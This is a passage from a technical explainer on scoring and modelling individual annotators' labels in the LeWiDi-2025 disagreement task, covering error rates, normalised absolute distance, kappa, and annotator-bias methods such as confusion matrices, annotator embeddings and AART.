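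If a model names one label and is right with probability *r*, its expected penalty is (1 − *r*) × 2/3. This is lower than the 1/3 penalty for naming no label only if *r* is greater than 1/2. For example, a model that gives entailment a probability of 0.45, neutral 0.35 and contradiction 0.20 has an expected penalty of 0.37 if it answers "entailment" and 0.33 if it names no label. Naming two labels gives a penalty of 1/3 if the annotator's label is one of them and 1 if it isn't, so it never scores better than naming none when the annotator chose one label.

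Sorensen and Choi required at least one "yes" for each annotator, which ruled out empty answers. That makes sense if the goal is to predict what people said, but whenever the model is unsure, an empty answer would have a lower expected error.

MER also has an annotator-blind floor, which is computed one label at a time. For each label, the best common answer is whichever of "yes" and "no" more annotators gave. The VEN annotators split evenly between entailment and neutral on "I agree with what you said.", so either answer has an error of 0.5 for each of those two labels, while "no" has an error of 0 for contradiction. The floor is therefore (0 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 1/3. Predicting entailment for everyone reaches it, and so does predicting no label for anyone.

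If annotators and model always name exactly one of three possible labels, each wrong prediction adds an error of 2/3, so MER is two thirds of the ordinary error rate. The best VEN score in the competition, 0.124, would then correspond to naming the right label about 81% of the time. With ten possible labels, the error for the same mistake is only 2/10, so MER is not comparable between datasets with different numbers of labels.

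### Did the VEN baseline give empty answers?

The most-frequent baseline scored 0.345 on VEN. This is close to 1/3, the error for an empty answer when the annotator chose one label, so the baseline may have answered "no" to everything.

The published counts allow a rough check. Sorensen and Choi report 1,505 ratings in the VEN training data but an average of 360.8 per annotator, or about 1,443 for all four. These figures are consistent if 1,505 counts labels and 360.8 counts the items each person labelled. Annotators would then have chosen about 1.04 labels per item, and an empty answer would have an average error of 1.04/3, or about 0.35.

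The other candidate is "neutral", the most common label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count 554 entailment, 977 neutral and 402 contradiction labels in the full dataset. At 1.04 labels per answer, the labels come from about 1,850 answers, of which about 873 don't include neutral. Predicting neutral every time would get 873 + 554 + 402 of the 5,550 questions wrong, for a MER of 0.33.

The official score of 0.345 is nearer to the first estimate. The random baseline also supports that estimate, because it scored 0.497, about what independent coin flips for the three questions would give, whereas picking one label at random would score about 0.45. The organisers therefore seem to have generated baseline predictions as separate yes-or-no answers, and "no" is the most common of these overall.

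But with only 50 test items, chance could easily move the score for "neutral" from 0.33 to 0.345. Ruiz and colleagues also report 0.33 for their version of the baseline on the training data, which fits "neutral" better than an empty answer. The organisers write only that the baseline used the most frequent label in the training set. The claim that it gave empty answers is therefore a fairly weak inference.

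In either case, a score near 0.345 doesn't show that a model has learned anything. Sarumi and colleagues' official entry scored exactly 0.345 on VEN. Their five later models each represented annotators differently but all scored 0.350, so they probably gave nearly the same answer for every annotator.

### Would F1 or kappa be better?

In perspectivist prediction, the usual classification scores, such as accuracy, precision and recall, still work because each annotator's own answer is the correct one for that annotator. Xu and Jurgens object that these scores assume a single correct label, but their objection applies when the scores compare a model with an aggregate label.

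The main reason to use a metric other than accuracy is label imbalance. Suppose five annotators label 20 items as ironic (1) or not ironic (0). On ten items their labels are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, and on the other ten they all answer 0. Of the 100 labels, 30 are "ironic" and 70 are "not ironic". The table compares four predictors.

| Predictor | "Ironic" labels found (of 30) | False alarms (of 70) | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Kappa |
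|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not ironic" | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Random, 30% "ironic" | 9 | 21 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A mediocre model | 20 | 20 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Best annotator-blind predictor | 30 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.60 |

The first and third predictors have the same accuracy, and therefore the same error rate of 0.30, even though one of them has learned nothing and the other finds two thirds of the "ironic" labels.

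F1 combines precision, the share of a model's "ironic" predictions that are right, with recall, the share of true "ironic" labels that it predicts. It equals 2*TP*/(2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*), where *TP* is the number of correct "ironic" predictions, *FP* is the number of wrong "ironic" predictions, and *FN* is the number of "ironic" labels missed. For the mediocre model this is 40/(40 + 20 + 10) = 0.57. F1 for "not ironic" is 0.77, and macro F1 is the average of the two. Always answering "not ironic" gives an F1 of 0 for the "ironic" class, so its macro F1 is only 0.41.

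Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance. The mediocre model answers "ironic" 40% of the time and the annotators do so 30% of the time. If their answers were independent, they would still agree on 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.54 of the labels. Kappa is the observed agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, (0.70 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54) = 0.35.

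Kappa is better than macro F1 for detecting a predictor that has learned nothing. It gives both the random predictor and the constant one a 0, while macro F1 scores the random one higher. But kappa is harder to interpret when it is low. Xu and Jurgens warn that agreement measures don't distinguish ambiguous items from unreliable annotators, so a low kappa between a model and a person could come from either of these, or from a bad model.

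The results of Sarumi and colleagues on MultiPICo show that the choice of metric can matter. In their own evaluation of five models, the one that represented annotators only by their identifiers had the second-lowest error rate, 0.323, but the lowest F1, 32.5, compared with 39.1 for the best model. It also had the lowest ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random "ironic" case above a random "not ironic" one. Its score of 52.7% was barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. A model that nearly always answers "not ironic" would produce this pattern.

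Lo and colleagues chose precision, recall and F1 for PERSEVAL. They report scores for the positive class, such as irony or hate speech, on datasets with two labels, and macro averages on their one dataset with more labels. Positive-class scores suit applications that have to find rare cases, but they don't count the negative cases the model correctly recognised.

The error rate is practical for a competition because it is defined for every item. If all five annotators answer "not ironic" and the model agrees, the F1 for irony on that item is undefined (0/0). The organisers needed a score for each item because they used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two systems item by item, to decide which differences were statistically significant. Under this test, the most-frequent baseline (0.316) tied for second place with DeMeVa (0.300) on MultiPICo.

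The comparison with the annotator-blind floor is still needed alongside F1 and kappa. The last predictor in the table gives all five annotators the same label on each item, yet it has the highest macro F1 and kappa. Its error rate of 0.20 equals the floor for these 20 items.

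## How is a prediction scored when the labels lie on a scale?

LeWiDi-2025 has two datasets with rating scales, CSC (sarcasm, 1 to 6) and Par (paraphrases, −5 to 5). It scores predictions on both with the normalised absolute distance (NAD), which is the average gap between the predicted and actual ratings divided by the scale's range. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

In the notation used for the error rate,

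NAD = (1/*a*) Σ|*t* − *p*| / *s*,

where *s* is the range of the scale. The score for a dataset is again the average over its items. (For soft labels on these datasets, the competition uses the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of probability one has to move along the scale, times the distance moved, to turn one distribution into the other.)

In Par, four annotators rated the pair of questions about aliens as −1, −3, 5 and 4. Suppose a model predicts 0, −3, 3 and 4.

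| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rating | −1 | −3 | 5 | 4 |
| Predicted rating | 0 | −3 | 3 | 4 |
| Gap | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The average gap is 3/4 = 0.75 points and the range is 10, so the NAD is 0.075. The error rate is 0.5, because two of the four predictions are wrong. A model that predicted 5, −3, −5 and 4 would have the same error rate but a NAD of 0.4.

### Is the range of a six-point scale 5 or 6?

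The published definition can be confusing. Leonardelli and colleagues include a factor of 100 in their formula, which would turn 0.075 into 7.5, but they report results as fractions, such as Opt-ICL's winning score of 0.156 on CSC. Sarumi and colleagues keep the factor. Nguyen and Dang (2025), in *twinhter at LeWiDi-2025*, leave it out, and their version fits the published scores. Leonardelli and colleagues also call the score NAD in their text but "MAD" in their tables, and Sarumi and colleagues expand MAD as "mean absolute distance".

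Sarumi and colleagues' results show how easily the units get mixed up. On Par, their five models scored between 0.29 and 0.35 on the competition's website, but between 3.46 and 3.66 in the team's evaluation on the development set. The larger figures are probably average gaps in rating points, since dividing them by 10 gives about 0.35 to 0.37. If they were percentages, they would be around 35. But the CSC scores in the same table are about 0.23, so the team must have divided those by the range of the scale.

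It is also unclear whether *s* is 5 or 6 for CSC, whose scale from 1 to 6 has six ratings but five steps. Leonardelli and colleagues define *s* as the range of the scale, which normally means the maximum minus the minimum, or 5. If *s* were 6, every score would be a sixth lower, and even a model that always predicted the wrong end of the scale would score 0.83 rather than 1.

Ruiz and colleagues, two of whom helped organise the competition, provide indirect evidence that the divisor is 5. They write that they divide by the range, as the organisers do, and that the result equals the error rate on binary labels. This is true only if the range of a 0-or-1 scale is 1, because dividing by the number of possible labels would halve the score. Their divisor also seems to be the official one, because their method got a NAD of 0.23 on the CSC training set, which they had not used for training, and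 0.231 on the official test set. If they had divided by 5 and the organisers by 6, the official score would have been about 0.19.

So *s* is probably 5, though this is inferred from the papers, not the scoring code. The official random baseline of 0.352 is consistent with both 5 and 6. Depending on how often annotators chose each rating, uniform guessing would score between 0.30 and 0.50 if *s* is 5, and between 0.25 and 0.42 if it is 6. The value of *s* doesn't affect the ranking within a dataset, but it does affect how many rating points a score represents. Opt-ICL's 0.156 is an average gap of 0.78 points if *s* is 5, and 0.94 points if it is 6.

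### The annotator-blind floor on a scale

Suppose a model has to give all four annotators of the alien item the same rating, *c*. The annotators' actual ratings are −3, −1, 4 and 5. If *c* is between −1 and 4, its distances from −3 and 5 add up to 8, and its distances from −1 and 4 add up to 5, for a total of 13. The total is larger for any *c* outside that interval, so the lowest possible NAD is 13/(4 × 10) = 0.325.

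In general, the best shared rating is the median *m* of the item's ratings, so

floor = (1/*a*) Σ|*t* − *m*| / *s*.

With an even number of annotators, any prediction between the two middle ratings, inclusive, minimizes the mean absolute error. This minimum is 0 when all annotators agree and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half choose each end of the scale.

The "hi" item, with ratings of 1, 3, 1 and 2, has a floor of 0.15. Predicting 1 for everyone and predicting 2 for everyone both reach it, although the first is right about two people and the second about only one. Swapping the predictions for A812 and A813 gives an error of 0.20, and misplacing everyone gives 0.30, both worse than the floor.

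A score below the floor on the alien item, such as 0.075, requires predicting different ratings for different people. But a program that answers 0 to every question in Par would score exactly 0.325 on this item, which is the floor, without reading it.

### Why the median is the best guess

A model seldom knows exactly what an annotator will say. Suppose it knows that someone will answer 1, 5 or 6 on the CSC scale, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The expected NAD is

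- for a guess of 5: (0.4 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 1)/5 = 0.38
- for a guess of 1: (0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.3 × 5)/5 = 0.54.

A guess of 1 has a lower expected error rate than a guess of 5 (0.6 compared with 0.7), but a higher expected NAD. The expected error rate is lowest when the guess is the most likely rating (the mode), and the expected NAD is lowest when the guess is the median.

Raising a guess by one point, from *p* to *p* + 1, widens the gap between the guess and the true rating by one if the true rating is *p* or lower, and narrows it by one otherwise. Raising the guess therefore reduces the expected gap as long as the probability of a rating of *p* or lower is below one half. In the example, this probability is 0.4 for guesses from 1 to 4 and rises to 0.7 at 5, so the best guess is 5.

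On a binary scale the median and the mode are the same label, so the choice between them doesn't matter for irony. On longer scales they can differ, which affects how a team should turn a model's output into a submission. Ignatev and colleagues set their language models to produce the most probable answer, which corresponds to the mode. Ruiz and colleagues queried a model several times for each item and submitted each annotator's most frequent predicted rating, which is also a mode. On the training data, this voting lowered the error on irony from 0.43 to 0.40 and on VEN from 0.32 to 0.30. The NAD fell only from 0.24 to 0.23 on CSC and stayed at 0.25 on Par. Taking the median of the same answers might have helped more on CSC and Par, but Ruiz and colleagues don't report trying it.

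The most-frequent baseline has the same weakness. Nguyen and Dang, like Ruiz and colleagues, describe it as each annotator's most common label. For the annotator in the example, it would predict 1 and score 0.54, while predicting the annotator's median, which is equally simple, would score 0.38. The median can never do worse than the most common label on the data from which both are computed. Beating the official baseline on CSC or Par is therefore less impressive than beating a median baseline would be.

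One can also train a model directly for the score, since a model that minimises absolute error learns to predict the median. Sawkar, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *LPI-RIT at LeWiDi-2025*, added absolute error to their system's training objective after the competition. Its NAD fell from 0.44 to 0.28 on Par and from 0.33 to 0.22 on CSC, but they also changed the text encoder and the information about annotators at the same time. Their best settings for CSC used an objective that ignores the order of the ratings instead of the new one, so the improvement there must have come from something else.

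### Are the steps between ratings equal?

NAD treats every step on the scale as equally large. On the CSC scale, mistaking "not so much" (3) for "somewhat" (4) counts the same as mistaking "mostly" (5) for "completely" (6). But Jang and Frassinelli count ratings of 4 and above as sarcastic, so only the first mistake changes whether the item is considered sarcastic. Someone who agrees with them might prefer to number the ratings 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8, so that the step from "not so much" to "somewhat" counts three times as much as any other. Numbering them 1 to 6 is no more neutral, since it also assumes how large each step is.

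Renumbering the scale can change which of two models scores better. If one model often confuses 3 with 4 and another confuses 5 with 6 equally often, they tie under the usual numbering, but the second scores better under the alternative. Renumbering doesn't change which label is the best guess, because the median depends only on the order of the ratings. The annotator in the example still has a median of "mostly". A poor choice of numbers therefore has little effect on the predictions of a model that predicts medians, though it can still distort the model's score.

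Annotators also use the same scale differently. Ignatev and colleagues describe a Par annotator, Ann3, who mostly gave 0 to question pairs that were unrelated but not contradictory, while the others gave negative ratings. A 0 from Ann3 can mean the same as a −3 from someone else. NAD compares each prediction only with the same person's rating, so these differences don't cause the serious problem they would in a score that compared annotators with one another. A model that predicts −3 where Ann3 gave 0 has failed to learn how Ann3 uses the scale, which is part of the task.

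A low NAD averaged over annotators may partly reflect annotators who use a narrow part of the scale, because their labels are easier to predict. If someone only ever answers 4 or 5 on Par, a model that always guesses 4 can't score worse than 0.1 for that person. The same model can be off by as much as 0.9 for someone who uses both ends of the scale.

### Chance levels and cautious answers

Dividing by the range gives every scale the same maximum score of 1, but it doesn't make scores on different scales comparable. The chance levels are different. Suppose an annotator uses all *n* ratings equally often and a program guesses at random. Of the *n*² combinations of rating and guess, 2(*n* − *d*) have a gap of *d*, so the average gap is

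(1/*n*²) Σ 2*d*(*n* − *d*) = (*n*² − 1)/(3*n*),

summed over *d* from 1 to *n* − 1. Dividing by the range, *n* − 1, gives an expected NAD of (*n* + 1)/(3*n*).

A program that always gives a middle rating does better. Its expected NAD is *n*/(4(*n* − 1)) if *n* is even and (*n* + 1)/(4*n*) if *n* is odd.

| Guess | NAD, 6 ratings (1 to 6) | NAD, 11 ratings (−5 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.389 | 0.364 |
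| Always a middle rating | 0.300 | 0.273 |
| Always the lowest rating | 0.500 | 0.500 |

All three programs have the same error rate, 5/6 on the shorter scale and 10/11 on the longer one. None of them uses any information about the text or the annotator, yet the cautious one beats random guessing by about 0.09 on both scales. On Par, the official random baseline scored 0.367, close to the 0.364 in the table. The most-frequent baseline was hardly better, at 0.362.

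When all ratings are equally likely, a middle guess has the lowest expected NAD because the middle is the median. But a middle guess doesn't have an advantage in every case of uncertainty. If an annotator is equally likely to answer 1 or 6, every guess from 1 to 6 has an expected NAD of 0.5. A middle guess therefore scores as well as a guess of 1 or 6, which is odd when the task is to predict what someone said. In the earlier example, a guess of 4 scores 0.42, better than the 0.54 for the most likely answer, even though the annotator never answers 4.

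Opt-ICL's results show why scores on different scales are hard to compare. Its NAD was lower (better) on Par than on CSC, at 0.119 against 0.156, but its average gap in rating points was larger, at about 1.2 against 0.8. Compared with the most-frequent baselines, it lowered the NAD by 67% on Par and 35% on CSC. This last comparison is the most useful because it takes some account of how hard each dataset is, but it relies on a weak baseline.

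### Alternatives to the absolute distance

Leonardelli and colleagues consider NAD more faithful to ordinal labels than plain accuracy, but they write that the evaluation of ordinal judgments needs further thought. Three other common measures can be compared on the same annotator. Suppose this person rates ten responses, giving four 1s, three 5s and three 6s. Three of the five predictors below each give every response the same rating. The fourth misses by one point every time, predicting 2 for 1, 4 for 5 and 5 for 6. The fifth is right about eight responses but predicts 6 for the other two, which the annotator rated 1.

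| Predictor | Error rate | NAD | Squared error | Macro absolute error | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Always 4 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Always 5 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0 |
| One point off every time | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Eight right, two at the wrong end | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.48 |

Lower is better in every column except the last. The bottom two predictors have the same NAD, although one is never right and the other usually is. Reporting the error rate next to NAD is the simplest way to tell them apart.

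**Normalised squared error** is the average of (*t* − *p*)²/*s*². A gap of five points counts 25 times as much as a gap of one, so the predictor with two large mistakes has five times the error of the one with ten small mistakes. The best guess is the mean of the labels the annotator might give, here 3.7, which makes "always 4" the best of the three constant predictors. Squared error therefore encourages cautious answers more than NAD does. If someone will answer 1 or 6 with equal probability, guessing 3 or 4 has an expected squared error of 0.26, compared with 0.50 for guessing either end. Lowmanstone and colleagues chose squared error for a study of 46 datasets, partly because it suits ratings on scales of different lengths.

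Macro-averaged absolute error is meant for annotators who use some ratings much more than others. It is the average gap for each true rating, averaged across those ratings and divided by the range. It makes little difference in the table because the three ratings are about equally common. If someone instead rates nine responses 1 and a single response 6, always answering 1 gives a NAD of only 0.10 but a macro-averaged error of 0.50, because missing the one sarcastic response counts as much as getting the other nine right. However, a rare rating can dominate the score. If the annotator chose the 6 by accident, half of the score depends on that mistake.

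Weighted kappa adapts Cohen's kappa to scales. The version in the table is

1 − (average squared gap) / (average squared gap expected by chance),

where the chance level comes from matching the predictions with the true ratings at random. As with ordinary kappa, anyone who always gives the same rating gets 0, so caution alone earns nothing. The score depends heavily on the weights, however. With plain gaps in place of squared ones, the last two predictors get 0.55 and 0.56, and the large difference between them disappears.

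Neither of the last two measures works well for single items or for people with few ratings. If all annotators of an item gave the same rating and the model predicts it for everyone, weighted kappa is 0/0. Computing the measures for each annotator avoids this on Par, where each person has 50 test ratings, but the average CSC annotator has only about four. Pooling all the CSC ratings would give a stable number, but a model could get a kappa above 0 just by predicting higher ratings for annotators who tend to give them.

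## How can a model learn one annotator's habits in training?

Some annotators give higher ratings than others do for the same items. This is the simplest form of annotator bias, which here means any stable difference between one person's labels and everyone else's, whether or not prejudice is behind it. In the notation used above, where *μ*(*x*) is the shared reading of an item, the bias is the deviation *δ*(*x*, *j*). Chew and colleagues separate personal opinions from general habits, but a model that only has to predict the label can treat them as one quantity. It can take several forms:

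- A constant offset on a rating scale is the same for every item, *δ*(*x*, *j*) = *b*(*j*).
- A preference for certain labels is the equivalent for nominal data. Each annotator has a number *b*(*j*, *k*) for each label *k*, which the model adds to that label's score before it turns the scores into probabilities.
- An item-dependent leaning changes with the text. Someone may be strict about jokes on religion and relaxed about jokes on politics.

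### A constant offset, worked by hand

Suppose three people rate four responses for sarcasm on the CSC scale.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Average | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Bea | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2.5 | −1 |
| Cem | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 4.5 | +1 |
| Average | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3.5 | |

If a text model predicts that a new response will average 4, adding each annotator's offset gives predictions of 4, 3 and 5. If the three annotators keep to their habits, the NAD is 0, compared with 0.13 for predicting 4 for everyone.

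The method fails near the ends of the scale. If Ann gives a response a 6, the highest score, Cem can't give it a 7. It also fails for annotators who give more extreme scores than the others. An annotator who answers 1 when the others average 2, and 6 when they average 5, may have an offset of zero, and the prediction would then be off by a point every time.

An offset can be useless even for an annotator whose habits are perfectly regular. Ann3, the Par annotator mentioned above, mostly gave 0 to unrelated question pairs where the others gave negative ratings. Suppose the others always give −3 to such pairs, Ann3 agrees with them about everything else, and half of the pairs are unrelated. Ann3's average offset is then +1.5. Adding it makes every prediction wrong by 1.5 points, while leaving it out makes half of them wrong by 3 points, so the NAD is 0.15 either way. Only a correction for unrelated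 pairs alone would help.

In CSC, an annotator's offset may reflect the author whose responses they judged rather than the annotator's own habits. Such an offset still improves predictions for that author's other responses, so a gain from adding annotator identifiers on CSC is weak evidence that a model has learned people's habits.

A label preference works the same way as an offset. For example, a model might use the text alone to give entailment a probability of 0.45, neutral 0.35 and contradiction 0.20. If one annotator has twice the usual odds of choosing neutral, doubling 0.35 and rescaling the three numbers to sum to 1 gives 0.33, 0.52 and 0.15. The prediction for this annotator changes from entailment to neutral.

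For item-dependent leanings, Yin, Agarwal and colleagues, in *AnnoBERT*, borrowed a method from recommender systems. It finds topics in the texts and gives each annotator a number for each topic, which represents how sensitive the person is to it. The leaning is then roughly

*δ*(*x*, *j*) = Σ *u*(*j*, *k*) *θ*(*x*, *k*),

where *u* is the annotator's sensitivity to topic *k* and *θ* is the topic's share of the text. Someone with +1 for religion and −1 for politics leans by +0.6 on a text that is 80% about religion and 20% about politics, and by −0.6 if the shares are reversed. AnnoBERT itself combined the annotators' vectors to predict an aggregate label, so it didn't test how well they predict individuals.

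### How much each annotator has of their own

The main methods differ in how many numbers they learn separately for each annotator and how many they share across annotators. The table is for two labels and a text encoder such as BERT-base, which turns a text into a vector of 768 numbers.

| Method | Numbers learned per annotator | Can the leaning depend on the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion matrix | 2 | Only through the hidden true label |
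| Separate output layer | 1,538 | Yes |
| Token in the input | 768 | Yes |
| Embedding added before one linear layer | 768 | No |
| Generated adapter | about 700, plus a large shared part | Yes |
| Cluster | none | Yes, but identically for the whole cluster |

### Confusion matrices around a hidden true label

Dawid and Skene published the oldest of these methods in 1979. As Xu and Jurgens describe it, each item has one true label *z* that nobody observes, and each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each answer for each true label. Training looks for the matrices that make the recorded labels most probable:

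maximise Σ log Σ *p*(*z*) Π *p*(*y* | *z*, *j*).

The outer sum runs over items, the inner sum over possible true labels, and the product over the item's annotators. The algorithm starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote. It estimates each annotator's matrix from that guess, uses the matrices to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

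Suppose Ann calls things ironic readily and Bea seldom does.

| True label | Ann answers "ironic" | Bea answers "ironic" |
|---|---|---|
| Ironic | 90% | 60% |
| Not ironic | 40% | 5% |

Suppose also that half of all items are ironic. If only Ann answers "ironic", the weight for a truly ironic item is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.18, and the weight for one that isn't is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.19, so the item is ironic with probability 0.49. If only Bea answers "ironic", the weights are 0.030 and 0.015, and the probability is 0.67. Both cases would be ties in a vote, but Bea's "ironic" is stronger evidence because she uses the label less.

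The matrices can also predict individual labels. If a text classifier gives a new item a 0.8 probability of being ironic, Ann will answer "ironic" with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80, and Bea with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.49. The best prediction is "ironic" for Ann and "not ironic" for Bea.

Ann's and Bea's labels alone are not enough to estimate these percentages. The model has five unknowns (two per annotator and the share of ironic items), but the frequencies of the four possible answer combinations give only three independent numbers. Longer scales need even more data, because a matrix for *K* labels has *K*(*K* − 1) free numbers. That is 110 for the eleven ratings in Par and 30 for the six in CSC, where the average annotator has only about 30 training labels.

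The bigger problem for perspectivist prediction is that the method assumes each item has a single true label, *z*. Once *z* is fixed, the text has no further effect on anyone's predicted answer, so a person who is strict only about religion looks unreliable. The method suits tasks with a correct answer and annotators who vary in skill.

### A separate output layer for each annotator

Davani and colleagues dropped the hidden true label. In the design they popularised, all annotators share a text encoder, which produces a vector *h*(*x*), and each has an output layer of their own:

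*p*(*y* | *x*, *j*) = softmax(*W*(*j*) *h*(*x*) + *c*(*j*)).

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities. Training adds up the errors only for pairs of text and annotator that have a label. Each annotator's layer weighs the 768 features differently, so religious insults can affect the prediction for one annotator and not for another.

With two possible labels, each annotator's layer has 1,538 numbers to learn (2 × 768 weights and 2 constants), and many annotators supply far fewer labels than that. In MD, the dataset of offensive tweets from the 2023 competition, 819 annotators labelled 60 tweets each on average. In *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023) compared separate layers with an ordinary classifier trained on majority labels. They calculated macro F1 over all labels pooled together, and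 also calculated it for each annotator and averaged those scores. On MD, the separate layers raised the pooled score from 72.0 to 74.2 but lowered the per-annotator average from 66.8 to 61.9.

Annotators with many labels dominate the pooled score, so the separate layers seem to have improved predictions for them while making predictions worse for everyone else. In support of this, the accuracy gap between the quarter of annotators with the fewest labels and the rest was 0.14 with separate layers and 0.03 with the ordinary classifier. The same explanation fits the poor results that Vitsakis and colleagues got from this design on small datasets.

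### Partial pooling

Annotators with few labels can borrow from the rest. A model without any pooling estimates each person's habits from that person's labels alone, and a fully pooled model assumes that everyone has the same habits, which makes it annotator-blind. Partial pooling lies in between. It treats the annotators as members of a population and pulls each estimate towards the population average, more strongly for people with fewer labels. For an offset estimated from *n* labels, the standard formula is

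estimated offset = *n* / (*n* + *σ*²/*τ*²) × average deviation.

Here *σ*² is the variance of a person's single ratings around their own offset, and *τ*² is the variance of the true offsets between people. Suppose the ratio *σ*²/*τ*² is 4 and an annotator's ratings have been one point too high on average. The estimated offset is then 0.5 with 4 labels, 0.88 with 30 (as in CSC), and 0.99 with 400 (as in Par).

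Xu and Jurgens conclude from their survey that the most successful models of disagreement partially pool information across annotators. They cite a 2018 comparison of Bayesian models, in which drawing the annotators' parameters from a shared population worked best, and a 2013 model that learned how strongly each pair of annotators should influence each other. These studies used different data and tasks, so the conclusion rests on a pattern across papers, not on one controlled comparison. Pooling also works poorly for annotators with few labels and unusual views, because it pulls their predicted labels close to everyone else's.

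### An annotator token in the input

An annotator token is an artificial word that stands for one person and enters the model together with the text:

*p*(*y* | *x*, *j*) = softmax(*W* *h*(token *j*, *x*) + *c*).

The model learns a vector of 768 numbers for each annotator's token and shares all its other parameters across annotators. Since the encoder relates every word in its input to every other word, a token can in principle change how particular phrases affect the predicted label. But training can settle on a solution in which the token has almost no effect, because the text usually explains much more of the label than the annotator does.

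Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, reported what looks like this failure. Four annotators had marked which human values, such as achievement or personal security, an argument appeals to. The researchers trained BERT in three ways to predict each annotator's labels, and counted any difference between the predicted labels as a predicted disagreement. The F1 score for finding real disagreements was 0.36 with a separate model for each annotator, 0.25 with a shared encoder and separate output layers, and 0.32 with a single model that had the annotator's identifier in its input text. A much larger model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, scored only 0.30 with identifiers. The researchers concluded that an identifier is not enough to tell annotators apart.

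The paper's appendix has different results for individual labels. Assuming that it lists the designs in the same order as the main results, F1 averaged over the four annotators and eight values is about 0.49 for separate models, 0.52 for separate output layers and 0.54 for the model with identifiers. The model with identifiers, which shares the most across annotators, would then be the best at predicting each annotator's labels. Separate models may find more disagreements partly because each makes its own mistakes, and a mistake about one annotator also counts as a predicted disagreement.

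In LeWiDi-2025, Sarumi and colleagues (team NLP-ResTeam) compared five kinds of annotator token. They built one from the annotator's identifier, one from the annotator's demographic profile, and one from past labels, by averaging the vectors of all texts to which the annotator had given a particular label. The other two were combinations of these. The table shows error rates for MP and VEN, and NAD for CSC and Par. Lower is better for both metrics.

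| Annotator information | CSC | MP | Par | VEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 0.241 | 0.322 | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| Profile | 0.247 | 0.322 | 0.340 | 0.350 |
| Past labels | 0.249 | 0.323 | 0.310 | 0.350 |
| Past labels and identifier | 0.248 | 0.336 | 0.340 | 0.350 |
| Past labels and profile | 0.246 | 0.353 | 0.290 | 0.350 |
| Most-frequent baseline | 0.238 | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.345 |

On three of the four datasets, every version did worse than the most-frequent baseline. On the official test for MP, the combination of past labels and profile had the highest error rate of the five. Sarumi and colleagues describe this combination as consistently the best on MP, but that holds only for their own evaluation.

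The comparison shows little about tokens in general, because Sarumi and colleagues calculated the text vectors in advance with a frozen encoder and added the annotator information afterwards, so a token could never change how the encoder processed a phrase. They name the lack of fine-tuning as a limitation. The tokens for past labels are also a problem, because each one belongs to a particular label, and at test time the model has to predict that label. They don't explain in their description of the method which token the model receives then.

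### Annotator embeddings combined with the text

An annotator embedding is also a learned vector for one person, but it joins the text's vector after the encoder has produced it:

*p*(*y* | *x*, *j*) = softmax(*φ*(*h*(*x*), *e*(*j*))).

The function *φ* combines the two vectors, and the choice of *φ* determines which kinds of bias the model can represent. Xu and Jurgens trace the approach to work by Kocoń and colleagues in 2021. Deng and colleagues extended it in 2023 with an additional vector for the labels that the annotator tends to give. Ignatev, Paperno and Poesio (2025), in *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation*, give their formula as

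*h*(*x*) + *α*₁ *e*(*j*) + *α*₂ *n*(*j*),

where *n*(*j*) is the vector for the labels. The model computes the weights *α*₁ and *α*₂ from the text and the annotator's vectors together, so a person's influence can be strong on one text and weak on another.

Mokhberian and colleagues chose a simpler combination for their model, AART. It adds the two vectors and passes the sum to one linear layer that all annotators share. The scores for the labels are then

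*W*(*h*(*x*) + *e*(*j*)) + *c* = *W* *h*(*x*) + *c* + *W* *e*(*j*).

The last term doesn't contain the text, so each annotator's 768 numbers only add one constant per label to the scores, which is the fixed preference described above. Joining the vectors end to end before a single linear layer has the same effect. With two labels, AART can make one person more likely than another to label texts offensive, but it ranks the texts in the same order for both. If Ann finds only the first of two tweets offensive and Bea only the second, AART can't predict all four labels correctly, whatever its parameters.

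AART's training objective has three parts:

loss = prediction error + *λ* Σ ‖*e*(*j*)‖ + *α* Σ contrastive loss.

The middle term penalises long vectors, which is a form of partial pooling. An annotator with few labels contributes little to the prediction error, so the penalty keeps their vector short and their predictions near the average. The contrastive loss moves two annotators' vectors together when the annotators gave the same text the same label, and apart when they gave it different labels.

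On MD, AART scored 69.7 for the average annotator, and separate output layers scored 61.9. On the pooled labels, the scores were 77.4 and 74.2. The accuracy gap for annotators with few labels shrank from 0.14 to 0.06. AART's advantage was smallest where data were plentiful. In EPIC, an English irony dataset in which 74 annotators labelled about 192 texts each, separate layers scored slightly higher than AART on the pooled labels, 66.8 against 66.2. Without the contrastive loss, training on EPIC was unstable, and the average score per annotator fell to 56.5, with a standard deviation of 7.9 over ten runs.

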